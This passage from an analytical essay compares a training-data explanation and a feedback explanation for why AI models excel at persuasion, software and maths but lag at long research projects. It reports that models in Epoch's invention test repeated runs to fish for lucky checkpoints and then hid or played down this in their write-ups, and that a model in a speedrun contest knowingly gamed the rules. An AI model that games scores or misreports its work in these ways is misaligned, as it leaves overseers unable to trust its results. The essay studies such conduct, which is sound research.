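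The evidence on learning from experience is thinner. Kirgis and colleagues cite an Epoch study in which three leading models, Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, played a complex board game 30 times and could write down lessons between games. Their play did not improve. All three are older than the models that did well on ARC-AGI-3 in November.

### Short tasks with plenty of feedback

Beth Barnes, who later contributed to METR's November report, set out the main rival explanation in *Risks from AI persuasion* (2021). She placed persuasion among "tasks that can be done with a short horizon" and thought it "easy to get large volumes of feedback". Her estimate of the cost was simple. A developer with $100 million could pay people $20 an hour to have ten-minute chats with an AI and then report their opinions. This would buy

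100,000,000 / 20 × 6 = 30,000,000

examples. At her rates, the 56,283 conversations behind the 2025 reward model would have cost about $190,000.

Long-term planning is much harder to train in this way. Barnes argued that training a system to persuade would be far easier than training one to act in the world for days or years, even if the developer waited several days before asking people for their opinions. When an agent fails after a month of work, the developer gets one poor score and little indication of which decision was wrong.

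Barnes also saw problems with the feedback. People's answers just after a conversation may not match what they believe, and it is harder to measure whether a change lasts and affects their actions. Her argument explains how persuasion could come before long-term strategic planning, but she gave highly competent persuasion only a 15 percent chance of becoming possible at least a year earlier. She gave a 30 percent chance to a milder form, such as an AI companion with the influence of an opinionated partner, and called these numbers "very made-up".

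Her explanation overlaps with the argument from training data, because she listed skilled human persuaders, whom a model can imitate, as another advantage. The two explanations differ most clearly on what would help a weak agent. If the data explanation is right, a large supply of human traces should help even if nobody can score the agent's own attempts. Under the feedback explanation, the agent should benefit from accurate scores that are easy to get, even if nobody has recorded a person doing the task.

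Compounding errors offer a different explanation. If an agent gets each step right with probability p and cannot recover from a mistake, it completes n steps with probability pⁿ. At p = 0.99, it completes 100 steps 37 percent of the time. Unlike the data explanation, this predicts that success falls with task length in every field, however many traces the field has, and that an agent will pass a given task on some attempts and fail it on others. METR found that, on tasks that take people 90 minutes to 3 hours, GPT-5 always passed about a third, always failed another third and varied on the rest.

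Differing human baselines could also create part of the gap. If so, comparing the same models with different people, such as faster typists in the persuasion studies or employees who already knew the project in METR's tasks, would change the gap. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, calculates that an error as large as the usual difference between people would move time horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a horizon of 27 hours could be anywhere from 12 to 62 hours. The doubling time changes by less than 10 percent in every version of the analysis.

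### Traces against feedback

The table sorts six abilities by how many human traces of each the web contains and how much effort it takes to score an attempt. "Strong" and "weak" compare the best public models of November 2026 with skilled people.

| | Feedback cheap | Feedback costly |
|---|---|---|
| Traces plentiful | Software (strong); persuasion (strong) | None of the six |
| Traces rare | Mathematics (strong); unfamiliar games (strong, but very weak in March 2026) | Computer use in long office jobs (weak); open-ended research (weak) |

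Programmers and forum debaters leave plenty of public records, and their attempts are quick to score because a program can run tests in seconds and a listener can rate her opinion right away. Games designed to be unfamiliar have few public records, but the game shows whether the player has won. For long office tasks, most of the work stays private and someone has to check the result. Research papers leave out most failed experiments, and an expert may need days to judge a new experiment.

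Two placements are debatable. School mathematics could go in the top row, because textbooks contain many worked solutions, which include most of what a student needs to see. Research mathematics belongs in the bottom row, because published proofs are finished artifacts. Short computer tasks could move to the left, because a program can check whether an agent has filled in a form on a practice website. It is much harder to check with a program whether a dinner was a business expense.

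In the table, persuasion has both advantages, traces and feedback, while long office work has neither. The familiar contrast between them would therefore look the same whether only traces mattered or only feedback did. Adding software and open-ended research doesn't help, because software also has both advantages and research also has neither. Studies that find models better at coding than at research are therefore weak evidence for either explanation.

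The data explanation predicts that models will be weak at mathematics and unfamiliar games, while the feedback explanation predicts that they will be strong. Models are strong at both. Reinforcement learning has driven the gains in mathematics, as Newsroom America notes, because a computer can check the answers. Performance on unfamiliar games rose from under 1 percent to 70 percent or more in eight months. The public web is unlikely to have gained many records of people playing such games in that time, so the improvement must have come mainly from what developers did.

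Developers may have made their own traces from an agent's successful attempts at similar games, which would fit the data explanation. This is plausible, but they could do it easily only because a game shows whether the player has won. The adapted setup also gave the same model another 30 points with no change in its training, so some of what looks like missing skill can be due to the software around the model.

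Quick feedback is not always enough for a model to improve. In the board game that models failed to master, they could see how each game went but did not get better over 30 games. The results went only into their notes and did not change their parameters, whereas Barnes's argument is about feedback in training, which does change parameters. A model can get plenty of feedback during a task and still lack the training that would teach it to use that feedback.

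The empty corner, an ability with many public records but no easy way to score an attempt, would be just as informative because the predictions reverse there. Judging philosophical arguments comes close. Philosophers publish their arguments with objections and replies, so the text captures most of what a critic does, but there is no answer key. Models did worse than people on METR's version of this task, which favours the feedback explanation. However, this is only one task, and philosophers don't usually give arguments numerical scores in print.

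The effects of AI and human persuaders both mostly faded within months, so the fading doesn't show that models are weaker than people at lasting persuasion. Models might still be expected to be weak at it, since they would learn it from the same texts as immediate persuasion, but feedback on whether it had worked would take months.

### Inventing a training method

Epoch AI's test of machine inventiveness is a good example of a result that fits both explanations. The test asks whether a model can discover something as useful as the method in a recent research paper that it has never seen. Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, describe the first version, based on a paper about Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a technique in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 each had 3,000 hours on graphics chips,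 no internet access, and instructions to invent a post-training technique that beat a strong existing one. Their result can be written as

(agent's score − existing method's score) / (SDPO's score − existing method's score),

so 0 means no improvement and 1 means a gain as large as SDPO's.

Sol achieved 35 percent of SDPO's gain on a generous reading. But its method slowed training, and the figure fell to 15 percent when Epoch compared scores after similar amounts of time. The gain also seems to have come from methods Sol had already learned. Fable 5 achieved 2 percent, which Owen and Bye treat as no improvement.

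Both models overstated their results. When they could not make progress, they repeated nearly identical training runs and benefited from random variation. On average, the best of ten runs of a useless method will score about 1.5 standard deviations above the method's true level. Fable 5 wrote in its notes that it repeated runs "purely to fish for better checkpoints", meaning saved versions of the model that happened to score well. It mentioned the repeated runs only in passing in its write-up, and Sol left them out. Both models described their methods at length without making clear that the methods did little or were mostly not new.

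The data explanation accounts for this quite well. A paper presents finished work, so its readers rarely learn which ideas failed first or how the researchers noticed that an apparent gain was luck. A model trained on many papers would learn how successful results are written up, and might write that way whether or not it had a result.

Slow feedback also explains it. At the $2.50 an hour assumed earlier, 3,000 chip-hours cost $7,500, so Barnes's $100 million would buy about 13,000 projects of this size, compared with 30 million conversations. Developers can score far fewer whole research projects than chats when training a model, and within one project the model can test only a limited number of ideas.

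Epoch also tested models that had been exposed to the answer. The SDPO paper was probably in the training data of GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, since both showed signs of recalling its details. Astra built its method on a partial version of SDPO and got the highest score, but did not match the original. Fable 5.1 started to implement SDPO but abandoned it after several negative experiments. Fable 5 also fell short of the original when the researchers gave it the paper's text.

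These extra tests show that a lack of ideas was not the only problem, but they don't distinguish between two other explanations, missing records and slow experiments. A paper leaves out the adjustments that made the method work, so a reader who has never seen such work done may fail to reproduce it. But Fable 5.1 might have continued if each negative experiment had taken a minute. A better test would change one thing at a time. Researchers could train one model on complete laboratory logs from other projects, and give another a smaller version of the problem on which each experiment took a hundredth of the time. If the logs helped more, the missing records would be the better explanation.

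### The same field with faster experiments

Contests in AI research come close to the second half of that test. In one, people compete to train a small image classifier to a fixed accuracy on CIFAR-10, a standard set of images, in the shortest time. *Fable is SOTA at CIFAR speedrun and specification gaming* gave several models 100 million tokens each to beat the human record of 1.98 seconds. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 failed. Claude Fable cut the time by 7.6 percent, to 1.828 seconds, by shrinking the images in a new way. It also broke the spirit of the rules several times, sometimes knowingly, and people had to regrade much of its work.

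*An apple picking model for AI R&D* describes a similar result with a small language model that trains in minutes. In about two days, an agent tried roughly 700 changes and kept about 20, which together cut the training time by about 11 percent. Just 3 percent of its ideas worked, but it could test one every four minutes. If each test in Epoch's experiment took 100 chip-hours (an invented figure), 3,000 chip-hours would be enough for 30 tests. At the same success rate, the agent would find less than one improvement on average.

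This comparison is better evidence for the feedback explanation than one between research and software. Private records of researchers at work are rare in both settings, yet a Fable model did well in one and badly in the other. The comparison is still weakened by the fact that contests leave more useful public records than ordinary research does. In one contest for training a small language model, entrants have set 77 record times since May 2024, cutting the time from 45 minutes to 1.4 minutes. Anyone can read the winning changes in order, much like a commit history. The contests also reward small improvements to an existing program, while Epoch asked for a new technique.

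Exaggeration is also easier to prevent when results are easy to score. For experiments on the language model contest, the company Prime Intellect used a fixed program that accepts a result only if the average error over eight runs is below 3.27859, slightly stricter than the contest's limit of 3.28. A lucky result would pass about one time in a thousand. The company added such rules after earlier models had repeated runs until one passed, as Sol and Fable 5 did in Epoch's test.

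Agents can speed up a laboratory without being able to complete a project alone, perhaps because they succeed at quick, checkable parts of research. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, summarises a November METR report on Anthropic. METR estimated that capabilities there were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025 (plausible range 1.3 to 3 times), and that work done by AI probably caused most of the increase.

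### Two papers that their reviewers rejected

Kirgis and colleagues tested agents running Claude Opus 4.8 on whole research projects that had no numerical target. The research questions came from two unpublished papers. One was about the personalities that language models adopt, and the other was about how to detect when a model for tables of data is given data unlike its training examples. Each agent had six days. Researchers from the original projects then reviewed the results and rejected both, scoring them 2 and 1 on a scale from 1 to 6.

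The agents did all the engineering. They read the literature, repaired crashing machines and ran hundreds of experiments. Of the 11 colleagues who answered this part of an advance survey, 9 had predicted that the agents would get stuck in errors they could not fix. The agents' research decisions were much worse than their engineering. One agent had planned to explore for about 42 hours but settled on a method after 5. The other rejected six approaches within 14 hours, argued that no solution of the kind could exist, and did not change direction in the 110 hours that remained before its original deadline. Each used less than half of its token budget.

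Training data and feedback could explain equally well why models are better at repairing a machine than at abandoning an approach. Programmers leave many public records of errors and their repairs, whereas researchers seldom write publicly about giving up on an idea after two days and starting again. Feedback on repairs also comes sooner. A developer can reward an agent for fixing a crash as soon as the program runs, but would have to wait days to learn whether abandoning an idea had been wise.

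*Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet* (Trehan and Chopra, 2026) gives more direct evidence that training text affects what a research agent does. It reports four attempts at automated research, three of which failed during implementation or evaluation. One of the six recurring problems it lists is a bias toward defaults from the training data. This evidence concerns habits that a model acquired from the data, however, rather than skills that the data failed to teach.

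The agents in the two experiments differed considerably in honesty. Kirgis and colleagues found no significant attempt to misrepresent results. Their agents started with attractive claims and dropped them when the evidence went the other way. GPT-5.6 Sol, which took part in both studies, registered its hypotheses in advance and reported a negative finding in a repeat of one project by Kirgis and colleagues. In Epoch's test, it inflated its score and did not mention the repeated runs. Its training was presumably the same in both, so a habit learned from published papers can't fully explain the exaggeration. Epoch had asked for a better score on a fixed measure, while Kirgis and colleagues had asked for a paper that would satisfy a reviewer. The kind of target seems to affect how honestly the model reports its results, though one repeat run is weak evidence.

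The agents also received plenty of criticism while they worked. Over fifteen rounds of revision, a reviewing model that saw only the finished paper never recommended acceptance and found many of the faults the human experts later found. The agents responded by adding qualifications and narrowing their claims, and they gave too much weight to the most lenient of the outside reviewing tools. As with the board game, feedback during the task did not help agents that had not learned to act on it.

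Developers could use such a reviewer in training instead, if its judgements were accurate. Kirgis and colleagues could not establish that they were, because both papers were bad and a reviewer that rejected everything would have done just as well. If AI reviewers can reliably tell strong papers from weak ones, scoring a finished paper will become easy, while records of researchers at work will remain rare. If the feedback explanation is right, models will then improve quickly at open-ended research, as they did at unfamiliar games, even if the experiments remain slow.
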